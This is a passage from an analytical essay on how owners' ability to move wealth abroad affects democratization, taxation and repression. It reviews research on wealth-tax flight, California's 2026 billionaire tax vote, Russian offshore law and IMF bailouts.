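Kuwait also raises a question about Freeman and Quinn's argument. By the late 1980s, its government earned more in some years from investments abroad than from selling oil, and the ruling family used foreign assets to support a government in exile after Iraq invaded in 1990. Few elites have had a more diversified portfolio. The family returned, allowed an elected parliament to meet again in 1992, and kept the power to appoint the government. Its money abroad had let it survive defeat, but the family still had as much reason to keep control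 of the oil at home.

### Which came first?

Rich, urban, educated and financially open countries differ from others in many ways that researchers can't measure, which is a problem for all these comparisons. *Income and Democracy* (2009), by Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues, finds that countries that grew richer over the past 500 years also tended to become more democratic, but that the connection weakens or disappears once the analysis allows for historical conditions that may have set countries on different paths. Boix's measures of schooling and urbanization could have the same problem, because they also rise along those paths.

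Boix answered in *Democracy, Development and the International System* that development does bring about democratic transitions and stabilize democracies, but that the size of the effect depends on other conditions. Even if he is right, this doesn't show how much of the effect comes from mobile wealth.

The effect of financial openness on democracy is hard to measure because governments choose how open to be. A debt crisis may force a dictator to lift capital controls and also bring down the regime. An elite that expects to lose power may lift controls first so that it can move its money abroad. In that case the expected transition to democracy causes the openness, even though the openness comes first in the data. Measuring openness five years before the transition doesn't solve this problem if the elite already expected the transition by then. Democracies may also open their economies for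 reasons unrelated to how they became democratic, so they could be more open on average even if openness never led a dictator to hold an election.

The bias can also run the other way. A secure dictatorship can let capital move freely because few owners want to take it out, while an insecure one restricts it. Openness would then be most common where democracy was least likely, and a simple comparison would understate any effect of openness on democracy.

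A better test would use changes in mobility that the regime didn't choose. Bedasso's model includes one, since it treats conditions in world finance as outside a small country's control. In the 1970s and 1980s, for instance, rich countries removed many of their own capital controls, and foreign banks became easier to use even for people whose governments forbade it. But these changes reached most of the world at about the same time, along with a debt crisis and then the end of the Cold War, so their effects are hard to separate. To isolate the effect of mobility, a researcher would need to find elites who had unusually good access to foreign banks for reasons unrelated to their politics, and check whether they gave up power sooner.

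## How far does the threat of exit hold down taxes, and whom does that serve?

Boix, Acemoglu and Robinson all assumed that voters keep taxes low when the rich can leave. This assumption is easier to check than their claims about democracy, because tax offices keep records of who moves and what they used to pay. People who fully agree about the mechanism have drawn opposite conclusions about whether the low taxes benefit anyone but the rich.

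### Restraint or veto

In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan (1980) assumed that the state, which they called Leviathan, collects as much revenue as it can and that elections do little to stop it. They wanted constitutions to limit what it may tax, and thought competition between governments could also help restrain it, since residents of a province that taxes too much can move to another. They wrote that "tax competition among separate units rather than tax collusion is an objective" worth seeking for its own sake.

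Brennan and Buchanan saw advantages in having many small governments, because people move short distances more readily and many governments would find it hard to collude. Many economists see advantages in a central government that collects taxes and shares the money with the regions, but Brennan and Buchanan compared this arrangement to a cartel, in which the central government punishes any province that sets lower taxes than the others.

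They also saw that competition can go too far. If a province can't keep outsiders from enjoying something it pays for, such as a clean river, everyone would rather live next door and pay nothing, and no province will provide it. They could not say in general whether this loss would exceed the loss from an unchecked central government.

Charles Lindblom described much the same mechanism and disliked it. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), he argued that markets automatically punish governments for laws that make business less profitable, because firms respond by investing less and laying people off. As in Bates and Lien's model, firms don't have to conspire. Officials see unemployment rising and drop the law, and they never propose many others. The argument also covers wealth that can't be moved, because owners only have to withhold investment.

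The disagreement is largely about where the tax money goes. In the earlier illustration of Boix's model, a poor voter owns 0.4 and the threat of exit cuts the tax from 60 percent to 20 percent. The cut lowers her income from 0.58 to 0.50 if the government shares out the revenue equally, but raises it from 0.16 to 0.32 if officials keep all of it.

As a casual test of their view, Brennan and Buchanan noted that local governments don't tax property at the rate that would bring in the most revenue. They took this as a sign of how strongly mobility restrains those governments. But homeowners also vote in local elections, so the low rates could equally mean that these governments were never Leviathans trying to maximize revenue.

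The evidence for Lindblom's veto isn't conclusive either. *Constraints on Democracy*, an article in the journal of Canada's Broadbent Institute, gives the example of Peru, where the stock market fell 12.5 percent the day after the left-wing candidate Ollanta Humala won the presidency in 2011. Humala then abandoned much of his program and replaced left-wing ministers with conservatives. But the fall in share prices doesn't show that money left the country, because every seller found a buyer at the lower price. Humala had also softened his program before the final round of voting to win centrist voters.

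The article also compares 28 European countries and Israel between 2000 and 2020. The richest tenth were more satisfied with democracy than people on middle incomes, and the gap was wider where capital could move more freely. Satisfaction is a rough stand-in for influence, because the rich may simply have been pleased with how their investments were doing.

### Taxing what owners spend

Lindblom supposed that a government that takes more from owners will get less investment. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein found that whether this happens depends on what the government taxes and when owners learn about the tax.

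Suppose an owner has made a profit of 100 and can either spend it now or invest it for a year at 10 percent.

| | Spend now | Invest, then spend next year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 40% tax on all profit | 60 | 63.6 | 6% |
| 40% tax on profit that owners don't reinvest | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| The same tax, starting next year | 100 | 66 | −34% |

An ordinary profits tax of 40 percent reduces a 10 percent return on investment to 6 percent. A tax only on the profit that owners take out to spend leaves the return at 10 percent, because it takes the same share whether they spend this year or next. If the tax rate is τ and the return is *r*, an owner who invests a dollar of profit gives up 1 − τ in spending today and gets (1 − τ)(1 + *r*) next year, so the tax cancels out. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that a government with the right taxes could shift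 almost any amount of consumption from owners to workers while private investment continued.

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that owners who expect the tax next year will spend now, so investment falls between the tax's announcement and its start. A left-wing party that campaigns on the tax for a year and then takes another year to pass it may face a recession before it takes effect. Owners also have to believe that the rate won't rise later, which brings back the problem of credible promises.

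The table leaves out investment abroad. Suppose the government treats money sent abroad as money the owner has spent. An owner with 100 then pays 40 in tax, invests the remaining 60 at 10 percent, and has 66 after a year if the other country doesn't tax her, the same as she would have had at home. This kind of tax can therefore exceed σ without driving capital out, unlike the taxes in Boix's model. It is in effect a tax on exit, and it works only if the tax office detects the transfer. An owner who moves the whole 100 abroad before the tax begins has 110 after a year.

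### Firms that need their neighbors

Torben Iversen and David Soskice, in *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), doubt that the most valuable firms can leave at all. These firms depend on skilled people who live near one another, learn from one another and move between neighboring employers. A drug company could put its head office anywhere, but it would have trouble persuading several thousand researchers to move with their families. Its σ may be high even if nearly all its equipment is easy to move.

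On this view, governments of rich democracies have much more freedom than Lindblom thought. If these governments do little for the poor, Iversen and Soskice mainly blame middle-class voters, who expect to do well in the advanced economy and don't want to pay for people who won't.

This helps explain how Denmark and Sweden combine open borders with high taxes. It does less to explain corporate tax rates. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman found that the worldwide average rate fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018. A company's researchers may be unable to leave Basel, but it can still assign their patents to a subsidiary in Bermuda. Competition clearly affected rates, but its effect on revenue is harder to see, since rich countries still collect roughly as much corporate tax relative to national income as they did in the 1980s. That is partly because they removed deductions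 as they cut rates and partly because profits grew.

### How many people leave

The best measurements concern rich people who move to escape a wealth tax. Even a 1 percent wealth tax takes a fifth of the income from an asset that yields 5 percent a year.

In *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024), Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues used tax records to study Sweden's unexpected repeal of its wealth tax, which took effect in 2007, and two earlier Danish reforms. They compared emigration rates among households that the reforms affected to different degrees. The Swedish repeal reduced emigration among the wealthy by 30 percent. But so few had been leaving that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run.

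When business owners left Sweden, employment in their firms fell by a third, mostly because some firms closed. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of those that closed. Raising the tax rate by one percentage point would cause enough departures to reduce employment across the economy by 0.02 percent.

The effect on revenue is more awkward for supporters of the tax. For each dollar that a higher wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted, the government collects 24 cents. It loses 22 cents because people leave and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. If nobody could leave, it would collect 46 cents, so migration raises the cost of each dollar collected from about $2.20 to $4.20. Sweden exempted private businesses in which the taxpayer owned more than a quarter, so many entrepreneurs paid no tax on their main asset. A tax without that exemption might drive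 out more of them.

Wealthy Norwegians reacted much more strongly. In 2022 Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent and also raised the tax on dividends. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, compared households worth more than 100 million kroner, about $10 million, with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group leaving each year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent. If nobody returned, about 4 percent of the group would be gone after twenty years at 0.2 percent a year, and about a third at 2 percent.

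Blandhol's model of the Norwegian economy predicts that wealth tax revenue will eventually fall by more than 80 percent, but output by only 1.3 percent. The prediction relies heavily on what happened in a single year, 2022. Some people who left then may have brought forward a move they were already planning, or feared that the new government would soon make leaving harder. Switzerland was also an unusually convenient destination, because its treaty with Norway ended a mover's Norwegian tax liability on the first day.

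Moving between American states is easier than moving between countries, yet most high earners don't do it to save tax. Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016), in *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, used tax records for everyone who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4 percent of them changed states each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population. Lower taxes drew some of them, but mostly to Florida, which has other attractions. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu (2019) studied California's 2012 decision to raise its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points. An extra 0.8 percent of the highest earners left the following year. The state lost 45 percent of the additional revenue it could have expected that year, mainly because people who stayed reported less income.

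Billionaires seem to be more mobile, at least late in life. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) cites a study by Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson of state estate taxes, which a state charges when a resident dies. The tax averaged about 8 percent for billionaires and reduced by 35 percent the number of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans who died in a state that charged it. The elderly Swiss taxpayers in Brulhart and Parchet's study, who showed no clear response, were much less rich. Moretti and Wilson still found that an estate tax would raise more than it cost in most states.

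These results can be turned into a limit on taxation. Let *e* be the percentage of taxable wealth that disappears for each percentage point of wealth tax. A small increase in the rate τ raises revenue until *e*τ reaches 1, so revenue is highest at

τ = 1/*e*

Boll and colleagues put *e* at 8 to 10 for moves between Spanish regions and about 10 for moves between Swiss cantons. If *e* is 10, Leviathan would charge 10 percent a year, which is more than most fortunes earn. No government charges nearly that much, so migration alone can't explain why wealth taxes are low. The formula assumes that people would respond to a 10 percent tax in proportion to their response to a 1 percent tax, which nobody has tested.

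In Switzerland, taxable wealth fell by 43 percent for each percentage point of wealth tax, and only about a quarter of the fall came from people moving. Counting the other responses as well as migration lowers the revenue-maximizing tax rate to about 2.3 percent.

### Money that moves without its owner

The EU Tax Observatory in Paris estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households held about $12 trillion of financial wealth in tax havens in 2022, or roughly 12 percent of the world's yearly output. It also estimated that owners were evading tax on about a quarter of this wealth, whereas a decade or so earlier they had evaded tax on nearly all the wealth held in havens. Banks in havens don't publish lists of their customers, so researchers have to infer much of the total from inconsistencies in international statistics, and the estimate could be far off.

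Countries also differ widely from the average. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Zucman found that offshore wealth equaled a few percent of national income in Scandinavia, but around 60 percent in some Gulf and Latin American countries.

Much of this money is in the haven only on paper. A Brazilian's account in Geneva may hold shares in American companies, or even Brazilian ones. Companies also shift profits on paper. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that multinationals book in tax havens more than a third of the profits they make outside their home countries. Such paper moves are the easiest kind of exit, but Lindblom's threat of unemployment is weakest for them because the jobs usually stay, as with the brewery that changed hands only on paper.

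### France, 1981–83

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981 on a left-wing program. His government raised the minimum wage and welfare benefits, nationalized large industrial companies and most of the banks, and introduced a wealth tax. Owners moved money abroad despite tighter exchange controls, and the government devalued the franc three times in about a year and a half. In March 1983, Mitterrand turned to austerity.

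Investors had reason to sell francs even if they had voted for Mitterrand and had no objection to his taxes, though many people on the left saw the episode as Lindblom's veto at work. France had expanded its economy while its trading partners were in recession. French households spent much of their extra income on imports, and inflation stayed well above Germany's. The European Monetary System tied the franc to the German mark, so investors could see that another devaluation was likely. Anyone who expected the franc to lose 10 percent of its value could gain by buying marks.

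Mitterrand could also have left the monetary system, let the franc fall and kept spending, as some of his advisers wanted. He chose to stay in, partly to protect France's position in Europe. Supporters of the veto theory can reply that floating the franc might have caused an even bigger outflow.

Capital flight helped end the Socialists' spending program, but it didn't make them give up the two policies that had most directly taken wealth from owners. The wealth tax remained until a conservative government came to power in 1986 and abolished it, and the big nationalized companies stayed in state hands until then.

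### California's Proposition 40

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the tax would apply to anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026. It would generally exclude real estate and pensions, and taxpayers could spread the payments over five years at extra cost. Ninety percent of the money would go to health care. A union of health workers sponsored the measure to make up for cuts in federal funding.

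The residence date made it harder for billionaires to avoid the tax by moving away. The sponsors filed the final text on November 26, 2025, which gave billionaires about five weeks to leave before that date. Anyone who left later would still owe the tax.

Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, counted six of 214 billionaires who had reportedly left in time to avoid the tax, and estimated that they would have owed $27 billion. Boll and colleagues thought at most four might have succeeded: Google's co-founder Larry Page, the investor Peter Thiel, the businessman Don Hankey and Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick. Excluding those four lowers their revenue estimate by only $15 billion. The difference between the $27 billion and $15 billion figures is probably due to Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, who began cutting ties with California but still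 worked there. California's residence rules are strict, and a court might have had to decide whether he was still a resident.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, committed to stay in California for eight years unless something unforeseen happened, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). In return, Meta gave him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the billionaire tax without losing control of the company. Mobile owners usually have trouble making such a promise believable, but Zuckerberg made his to Meta, not to the state.

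Estimates of the revenue varied widely. Boll and colleagues expected the tax to raise between $89 billion and $128 billion, with income tax losses of at most $0.56 billion a year. Saez had advised the initiative's designers without pay. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise "tens of billions", with a yearly loss of less than $1 billion. Newsweek reported an estimate by researchers at the Hoover Institution that the tax would raise about $30 billion but eventually leave the state $38.9 billion worse off. *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, by CalTax, a taxpayers' group that opposed the measure, reported an estimate of the yearly loss that included wider damage to the economy.

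Much of the dispute is about how long the departures would last. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, a permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth about $67 billion today, more than twice what the pessimists expected the tax to raise. Boll and colleagues objected that it makes no sense to stay away forever because of a one-time tax. But *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, which presents an earlier version of the pessimistic estimate, argues that nobody should regard the tax as one-time, because the measure would have changed the state constitution. Billionaires had reason to suspect that more taxes would follow. California's voters, like the poor majority in Boix's model, had no way to promise that they would stop at 5 percent, and after losing, the campaign said it would put a tax back on the ballot in 2028 if patients were still unprotected.

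The pessimists had a weaker case on how much income tax the billionaires paid. Boll and colleagues estimated that they paid about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year. Page and Brin owed no California income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends. If every billionaire left, it would take 25 years of lost income tax to cancel out the revenue from a 5 percent wealth tax. California would still collect most of the other taxes, because it taxes companies on their sales in the state and taxes buildings there wherever their owners live. An owner who pays almost no income tax would take little of that revenue away by leaving, which weakens the threat to go.

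The owners also used their money to fight California's proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reported that opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Their main committee took in more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. As of the November 9 count, 52.9 percent had voted against the tax.

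Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, a rival measure that bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). Brennan and Buchanan had recommended this kind of constitutional limit, but billionaires supplied most of the measure's $159 million in funding, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026).

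The result fits the theory that voters restrain themselves because the rich may leave. Governor Gavin Newsom and other opponents warned that they might. But voters also heard that the revenue might go to the wrong services, and advertisements for Proposition 42 presented it as protection for ordinary people's pensions. The vote totals don't show how much fear of exit mattered compared with these messages or the campaign spending. The warnings also remain untested because the state never collected the tax. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that exit gives owners an automatic veto. About 47 percent voted for the tax despite the warnings, and owners who could rely on a veto would have had little need to spend $333 million.

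### Agreements between governments

In *Globalisation, taxation and inequality*, Zucman (2023) argues that mobility is partly a policy choice, because governments can cooperate to make leaving less profitable. Until 2017, a German with a Swiss bank account could often leave it off his tax return without anyone noticing. Now the Swiss bank has to report the account each year, and the German tax office receives the information. More than 100 countries and territories take part. The United States does not fully participate. Its own law makes foreign banks report Americans' accounts, but it sends less information back.

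Many developing countries are outside the system, no international auditor checks whether banks report truthfully, and real estate is not covered. Zucman and his colleagues found that foreigners owned about $146 billion of property in Dubai in 2019. Of 227 Norwegian taxpayers who owned some of it, only 66 had declared it on their wealth tax returns. In December 2025, about two dozen governments announced plans to start exchanging information on real estate by 2029 or 2030.

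For companies, around 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. If a subsidiary pays 5 percent in a haven, the parent company's government can collect the other 10. The haven may then decide to collect it first. With a minimum foreign tax of *m*, the highest home tax at which an owner would stay becomes

1 − (1 − σ)(1 − *m*)

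For profits that a company can move on paper at no cost, σ is 0, so the minimum raises this limit from zero to 15 percent. For a business with a σ of 0.3, it raises the limit from 30 to about 40 percent.

The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the minimum tax in 2024, but the United States refused to join on the original terms. Under a compromise in January 2026, other governments agreed not to collect the top-up tax from American multinationals through their parent companies or sister subsidiaries. A country where such a company operates can still charge its own minimum tax on the profits made there. The rules also exempt some profit in proportion to a company's payroll and equipment, so a low-tax country can still attract factories more easily than it can attract shell companies.

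Brennan and Buchanan would presumably have seen the minimum tax as a cartel of Leviathans, while Lindblom's followers see it as giving voters back a choice they had lost. Neither agreement does much about a rich person who actually moves. If the German becomes a resident of Dubai, the Swiss bank reports his account to Dubai. Zucman suggests that countries could keep taxing wealthy former residents for ten or fifteen years, crediting the tax they pay in their new country. The United States already taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a federal wealth tax would be much harder to escape than California's. Newsom, who opposed Proposition 40, wants a federal minimum tax on the very rich.

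## When does the ability to leave weaken reform or strengthen repression?

In the bargains described so far, a ruler or a majority of voters gives something up to keep owners in the country. Owners don't need such a bargain if they can get what they want abroad without really leaving. In the 1990s, the reformers who designed Russia's privatization hoped the new owners would press for secure property rights. Twenty years later, the richest owners had a good deal of legal protection, but much of it came from London, Stockholm and Cyprus.

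### Using other countries' courts

Sharafutdinova and Dawisha (2017), in *The Escape from Institution-Building in a Globalized World*, argue that foreign legal protection helped prevent the rule of law from developing in Russia. People with assets would normally organize and lobby for better institutions, but they have less reason to do so if they can hold their companies through Cyprus, write contracts under English law and settle disputes in foreign courts.

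Suppose an owner with 100 expects to lose 30 to corrupt officials and dishonest judges, and honest courts would reduce the loss to 10. Her share of a successful campaign for honest courts would cost 8, so she joins it. Now suppose an offshore company costs her 4 and reduces the expected loss to 12. Her total loss is now 16, and honest courts would save her only 6, less than the 8 she would spend on the campaign, so she drops out. A baker who can't afford lawyers in London would still gain a fifth of his wealth from honest courts, but nobody in the government is likely to listen to him.

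As evidence, Sharafutdinova and Dawisha describe how Russian owners use foreign institutions. The methods include buying property abroad and "round-tripping", in which money goes to an offshore company and returns to Russia as foreign investment. Kluge (2017), in *Can Regulatory Competition Improve Contracting Institutions?*, gives some idea of the scale with a 2012 survey in which eleven Russian law firms asked 300 clients about their important deals. Most of the clients used foreign law for at least 90 percent of them. Only 14 percent cited foreign partners as a reason, while 67 percent complained about Russian commercial law and 62 percent about the courts, so these were largely deals between Russians. The law firms were losing business to foreign competitors and had an interest in publicizing the problem, but that interest is unlikely to account for figures this large.

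The merchants in Bates and Lien's account wanted to go on trading in the kingdom, and the king wanted the tax on their wool, so both sides could gain from a deal. A Russian metals company with a Cypriot parent is more like the brewery whose owner moved only the legal title abroad. The company goes on smelting in Siberia, while its owner can take disputes to a London court. Most of the wealth stays in the country whatever the ruler does, so he has little reason to concede anything.

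The richest owners may never have wanted good courts. Kluge notes that they profited from weak property rights in the 1990s. An owner who is still taking over other people's companies wants weak legal protection for those companies and strong protection for his own, and offshore ownership lets him have both.

In *Control and Access*, Logvinenko (2018) finds a similar pattern in three struggles over Russian property: the mass privatization of 1992–94, the "loans for shares" deals that gave a few bankers large state companies, and the takeover of the biggest companies by Vladimir Putin's circle. Each time, the insiders resisted foreign investment until they had control, then welcomed foreigners as minority shareholders. Foreign investment raised the value of their shares and made their companies harder to seize. Russia removed most of its restrictions on capital movements in 2006, after Putin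 had limited political competition. Freeman and Quinn expected that elites who sold assets to foreigners would have less to fear from democracy. But Russia's insiders sold only minority stakes, so they could still lose control of their companies, and that control depended on their connections to the regime.

Fear could explain the owners' silence just as well. In 2003 the government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. It later broke up his oil company, Yukos. If such fear raises the cost of campaigning for honest courts from 8 to more than 20, the owner in the illustration keeps quiet even without an offshore company.

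Foreign competition did lead to one reform. Russian law firms were losing clients to English law, so they drafted and lobbied for changes to the civil code. The new code included warranties, options to buy or sell, and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have kept their promises. Putin complained that nine out of ten major deals by large Russian companies weren't governed by Russian law. But while this reform was under way, he abolished the country's highest commercial court. Its chairman, Anton Ivanov, had made commercial judges publish their decisions and had criticized officials for putting pressure on them. Kluge concludes that competition can improve written law but can't restrain the ruler. That seems right for Russia, since independent judges might have been a serious threat to the Kremlin's power and escrow rules were not.

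### When each departure endangers the owners who stay

Russian owners protected themselves without obviously harming one another. In the model from *Investment in the Shadow of Conflict* (Shadmehr, 2019), however, capitalists who move their money abroad endanger the other capitalists.

Capital flight and revolt can reinforce each other. Successful revolutionaries would confiscate whatever capital is in the country, and nobody knows exactly how many rebels it would take to bring the regime down. Capitalists who think the regime is weak therefore send money abroad. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. Workers who join a revolt give up their wages, so lower wages leave them with less to lose, and more of them join. Other capitalists foresee this and move their money too. But scarcer capital earns higher returns, which tempts some owners to keep theirs at home.

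Let *n* be the share of workers who would never revolt and *s* the satisfaction the others get from joining a successful revolt, measured in money. The regime falls if the share of workers needed to topple it is less than

*T* = (1 − *n*)(1 − *w*/*s*)

where *w* is the wage that a wavering worker expects to give up. It depends on how much capital can leave:

*w* = (*K*^α − *rM*) × (1 − *n*^(1 − α))/(1 − *n*)

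*K* is all the capital in the country, *M* the part that can move, *r* its return abroad and α the share of income that goes to capital.

As an invented example, suppose a quarter of workers would never revolt, *s* is 1.25, *K* is 1 and α is one-half. Capital earns 0.5 at home, and its return abroad, *r*, is 0.4. If no capital can move, *w* is 0.67 and *T* is 35 percent. If half of it can move, *w* falls to 0.53 and *T* rises to 43 percent. If toppling the regime takes 40 percent of workers, it survives in the first case and falls in the second, even though the workers are no more committed to revolution.

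In Shadmehr's model, the loop would disappear if there were only one capitalist, because he would keep his money at home whenever that was enough to save the regime. Small owners ignore the harm they do to one another, so before they know how strong the regime will be, they may want the state to forbid all of them to take money out. In earlier theories, by contrast, governments usually imposed capital controls on the rich to benefit people with less capital.

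The rich support capital controls only if the lower risk of revolution is worth more to them than the option to move their wealth abroad. Suppose a capitalist gets 100 if the regime survives and could save 40 from a revolution by moving the mobile half of his wealth in time. With controls, the chance of revolution is 10 percent and he can expect 90. If free movement raises that chance to 40 percent, he can expect only 76, so he wants controls. If it raises the chance to just 15 percent, he can expect 91 and prefers free movement. Higher returns abroad also make controls less attractive, so Shadmehr expects the rich to support them mainly in the early stages of globalization.

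Boix argued that owners of mobile wealth resist democracy less because they have less to lose. Shadmehr calls this the Boix effect and contrasts it with a "Marx effect", in which freer movement of capital makes revolution more likely and so gives the rich more reason to repress workers. For example, a capitalist might lose 100 in a revolution with capital controls and 60 without them. If some amount of repression lowers the chance of revolution by 5 percentage points either way, it is worth 5 to him with controls and 3 without, and the Boix effect dominates. But controls may already have made revolution unlikely, so that the same repression lowers the chance by only 2 points with controls, against 5 without. Repression is then worth 2 with controls and 3 without, so the rich want harsher repression when they can move their money abroad.

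Shadmehr cites Nazi Germany, which crushed the unions and introduced comprehensive exchange controls under its New Plan of 1934, as an example of controls combined with repression. For repression with few controls, he cites Latin America's right-wing military regimes between the 1960s and the 1980s, including those of Argentina and Chile. Because the model can produce either combination, one example of each is weak evidence for it. The timing also weakens the German example. Germany first imposed exchange controls during the banking crisis of 1931, before Hitler took power, and by 1934 the Nazis had already banned the unions and the parties of the left. A shortage of foreign currency explains the New Plan better than capitalists' fear of revolution does.

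Some evidence is consistent with the loop. About $50 million a day left Iran in the months before the 1979 revolution, and capital flight from Egypt and Tunisia increased in 2010, just before the Arab Spring. But owners would also have moved their money if they had merely expected unrest. Shadmehr also assumes that workers revolt out of conviction. He acknowledges that if workers wanted to seize the capital, keeping it in the country would give them more reason to revolt, which would counteract the loop.

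### When only the elite can leave

In *The Dynastic Transmission of Power, Exit Options and the Coevolution of Rent-Seeking Elites*, Silve and Verdier (2023) ask what happens when some people can leave more easily than others. In their model, parents pass on political influence much as they pass on money. Families with enough influence form the elite, which sets a tax on everyone and keeps the proceeds. "Tax" here includes bribes and extortion. The elite widens from one generation to the next if outsiders earn enough to invest in their children's influence, and otherwise stays closed.

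The table uses Silve and Verdier's equations with invented numbers. The elite is 10 percent of the population. Everyone's resources earn 100 at home before tax, or 90 abroad before the cost of moving them. Moving everything costs 45 where leaving is hard and 5 where leaving is easy for everyone. In the middle column, moving everything costs the elite nothing and outsiders 45.

| | Hard for everyone | Easy for the elite only | Easy for everyone |
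|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the elite chooses | 47% | 50% | 10% |
| Outsider's income | 60.4 | 58.9 | 90 |
| Elite member's income | 337 | 340 | 190 |

When everyone can leave easily, the elite keeps the tax at 10 percent because anything higher would drive resources abroad. When only the elite can leave, its members move their own resources abroad and stop paying the tax. They can then set whatever rate collects the most from everyone else.

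The difference between the first two columns is small, but it can determine whether outsiders ever gain power. Suppose a family needs an income of 60 to get its children into the elite. Outsiders earn that much when leaving is hard for everyone, and over the generations the whole population gains a share of power. When only the elite can leave, outsiders fall just short, and the same families rule indefinitely.

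An exit open only to the elite can also leave the elite worse off. Suppose the ruling group is 70 percent of the population, closer to a restricted electorate than to an oligarchy. Its members now supply most of the tax revenue. If they can move their resources at no cost, they will move all of them abroad at any tax above 10 percent, so the group sets the tax at 10 percent instead of 23. Outsiders' incomes rise from 78 to 90, while members' incomes fall from 106 to 104. The members would do better if none of them could leave so easily, but each would use the exit if it were available.

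Silve and Verdier think this explains a disagreement between two schools. Hirschman and many later economists expected exit to discipline governments, whereas dependency theorists argued that ties to rich countries helped the elites of poor countries exploit their own people. Both can be right, depending on who can leave. In a two-country version of their model, better government in one country encourages better government in the other if everyone can move resources between them. If only elites can, a well-run neighbor can make government worse by giving those elites a safe place for what they extract. London's courts could therefore treat Russian owners fairly and still contribute to bad government in Russia. This is a theoretical possibility that Silve and Verdier do not test with data.

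### Money that leaves before the IMF arrives

Elites with wealth abroad may also care less whether the economy at home collapses. Kern, Nosrati and colleagues (2023), in *Crash for cash*, argue that well-connected people can profit while their government borrows too much, move the gains offshore, and leave the rescue to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. In November 2007, a World Bank representative remarked privately that Tajikistan's president knew he would have to ask for an IMF loan. Between that quarter and the next, Tajik deposits in offshore financial centers rose by more than $222 million. The government finally applied for the loan in March 2009, and it was for $116 million.

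Kern and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 162 countries between 2000 and 2018. Where offshore deposits rose by one standard deviation, the predicted probability of an IMF program increased by up to 8.4 percent, and the program came with at least 1.5 more binding conditions. They suggest that elites whose money is safe will accept almost any conditions, because ordinary citizens bear the consequences. If so, elites who can move their money abroad agree to reforms rather than block them.

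In *Elite Capital Flight*, Reinsberg and Kern (2024) compare IMF programs with emergency credit from China's central bank, which comes without the IMF's conditions. In the year before an IMF program, the share of a country's foreign deposits held in offshore centers was about 14 percent higher than expected. They found no consistent increase before programs that followed natural disasters, which nobody can anticipate. After governments drew on Chinese credit, the share rose by about 92 percent, though the margin of error runs from 24 to 160 percent. When they analyzed both kinds of lending together in a much smaller sample, the IMF result disappeared.

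Aiyar and Patnam (2021), in *IMF Programs and Financial Flows to Offshore Centers*, found no detectable increase in offshore deposits after the IMF paid out its loans. This is evidence against the simpler suspicion that elites steal the loan itself. It is consistent with the other studies, because money moved offshore before the program would not show up as an increase afterward.

A bigger problem is that the banking data don't show who owns the deposits. Tajikistan's state aluminum company, its largest exporter, sold its metal through a company in the British Virgin Islands, so some of the $222 million may have been export earnings that never reached the country. Anyone who expects a currency to collapse also has reason to sell it, whether or not a bailout is coming. Kern and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the relationship disappears in financial crises that don't involve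 the IMF.

### How much protection a haven gives

A defender of exit can accept most of this and still ask what would have happened to the owners without it. A business owner with an enemy in the ministry can't wait twenty years for honest courts. One participant in a debate about Russian litigation told The Moscow Times (2013) that companies accept the enormous cost of suing abroad because they might "lose everything" in a Russian court.

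Offshore companies also let owners sue their own government. Many treaties let foreign investors sue a state before neutral arbitrators, and an owner who holds a domestic business through a foreign shell company counts as a foreign investor. Kalyanpur and Thrall (2021), in *Exporting Capital, Importing Law*, found that suits by owners against their own governments make up 8 percent of the cases under these treaties and 41 percent of the damages. Much of the 41 percent probably comes from Yukos, whose main shareholders held their stakes through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. In 2014 arbitrators awarded them about $50 billion, but Russia had seized the company years earlier and refused to pay. Such an award may still make later seizures look more expensive.

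The haven can also turn owners away. In 2013 an English court refused to hear a claim by Yelena Baturina, the wife of a former mayor of Moscow, because the dispute's links to Russia were overwhelming, although the contract specified English law. The Moscow Times' *Russian Business Takes Legal Disputes Abroad* (2015) reported that an appeal court reversed the decision a year later. The home government can interfere too. NYU Law's *Stress-Testing Arbitration* describes a 2020 law that lets Russian courts claim exclusive jurisdiction over cases involving foreign sanctions, even if the contract requires disputes to be settled in Paris.

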